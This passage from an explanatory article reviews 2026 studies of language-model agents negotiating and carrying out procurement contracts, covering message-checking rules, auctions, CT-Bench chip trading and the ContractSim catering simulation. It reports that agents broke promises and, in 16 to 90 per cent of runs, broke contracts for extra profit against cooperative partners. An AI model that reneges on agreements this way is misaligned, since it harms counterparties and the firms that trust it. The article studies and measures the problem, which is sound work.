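Vaccaro and colleagues also used results from a preliminary round of the competition to simulate competitions of different sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same winner to emerge at least 95 per cent of the time. A firm that compares two agents on ten sample deals may pick one that did better only by chance.

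### Rules for the messages

Standards such as Google's Agent2Agent let agents from different firms exchange messages, but they do not check whether an offer makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding fixed negotiation rules and a program that checks each message before delivering it. For example, every offer must have the right turn number, and no agent may change the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the program sends it back. If an offer is only suspicious, for example because it is worse for its sender than the previous one, the program delivers it with a warning.

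In Albayaydh and Zhao's main test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good, for 400 points. Splitting both goods equally seems fair but yields only 300 points, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with two small Llama models. The table gives the average result of successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

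| Model | Free dialogue | Fixed format | Fixed format and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

The fixed format led to agreement in every trial. Checking made the smaller model's results clearly more consistent, but for the larger model the change from 7 to 6 could easily be chance. The rules did little to improve the smaller model's deals, which stayed close to an equal split. A checker can confirm that both agents accepted the same valid offer, but it does not search for a better one.

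Even recognising an agreement was difficult in free dialogue. Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded three of the smaller model's conversations as failures. When they read the conversations, they found that two were real agreements with the word "ACCEPT" missing or misplaced. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counteroffer. In procurement, mistakes like these could leave a supplier preparing an order that the buyer's system never recorded.

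Another test was an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The winning Llama 4 Scout agent bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials, but the winning Llama 3.1 8B agent did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A language model may therefore not bid its true value even when that is the best strategy. In a third test, three agents dividing up tasks reached agreement in one of 24 attempts, partly because of errors in the experiment's design.

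### Contracts in code and in plain language

Most supply contracts take weeks or years to carry out, so an agreement is only useful if both sides keep it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using CT-Bench, a game for two agents on a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, an agent must use a chip of the same colour. One agent has only red chips and the other only blue, apart from two green chips each for the start and goal. They can promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, and can break these promises.

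Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Agents may have missed some of these payments because they had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a language model converted the agreement into a short piece of code, both agents approved it, and a program made the payments automatically. In another, the conversation served as the contract, and a language model judged before each move whether that contract applied.

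On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with the coded contract and only 46 per cent with the plain-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per agent when each needed 2. Agents with the coded contract made additional trades to cover the rest, but those with the plain-language one proposed fewer than half as many, often arguing that the contract already covered their needs. The plain-language contract would have helped if the agents had kept trading, but because they traded less, they did worse than with no contract.

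Where one agent could reach the goal alone, the coded contract raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger one's. A powerful buyer may therefore have little reason to agree to such a contract. For five of the six models, Wyse and colleagues ran each board only once with each type of contract, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single model or board.

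*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary procurement. In its simulation, ContractSim, two agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The agents wrote good contracts when conditions were stable. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple program that conceded gradually did better. Unless told to, the agents did not add clauses for when something went wrong.

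The agents also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16 to 90 per cent of runs against a cooperative partner, depending on the model and setting. Direct instructions or incentives such as penalties reduced this to 2.8 to 13.1 per cent, but also cut profits considerably. A firm that judged an agent only by the contracts it signed would miss this behaviour.

### What the equilibrium benchmark assumes

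Equilibrium gives a fixed standard for the possible joint profit and the number of rounds, which a comparison with human negotiators could not provide. But the equilibrium Liang and Xu use assumes that both firms know each other's costs, prices and patience, calculate without error and expect the other side to do the same. A real buyer rarely knows its supplier's production costs. The game also ends after one deal and gives both sides nothing if they fail to agree, whereas a real buyer can often turn to another supplier, and either side may accept a worse deal now to keep a good relationship.

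An equilibrium strategy is a best reply only to a counterpart that also follows the equilibrium, so it is not always the best strategy for a firm's own agent. Of the three strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro was furthest from the equilibrium benchmark when buying from other providers' models, but it did very well in those deals. A firm that chose the agent closest to equilibrium could therefore end up with one that earns less.

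Sajja and Zimmermann found that equilibrium is of limited help for contracts that the parties have to carry out over time, because such games have many equilibria, including some in which nobody trades. They therefore measure a contract by what each side would earn if both kept to it.

Liang and Xu left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround real procurement systems, to measure the models themselves. The 19.2 per cent rate of loss-making contracts therefore does not predict the rate at a firm that has such checks. A conventional program could reject any contract priced below the seller's cost and, if the buyer's sales forecast is sound, any contract that would lose the buyer money. The experiments don't show whether the agents would then find a better contract, repeat the same offer or run out of rounds.

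A profit check also does not prevent an uneven split of the gain. With high demand, a buyer that gets 38 per cent of the joint profit still earns about $820 and passes the check, even if it would have earned $1,300 with another model. The buyer cannot calculate its share from the contract alone because it does not know the supplier's costs. It can only compare the price with past purchases or competing offers.

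The two firms' limits can also conflict. Suppose a buyer's program forbids paying more than $3,400 for 80 units, and the seller's program forbids accepting less than $3,500. Each limit seems reasonable and passes its own firm's tests, since either firm would still earn about $1,000 or more at its limit. But the agents can never agree on this order, and both firms lose their share of a $2,161 joint profit. Each firm's records would show only that the other side refused every offer within its limit. A rule that sends such cases to a person, like the one Pactum describes, would give the firms a chance to discover that their limits are only $100 apart.
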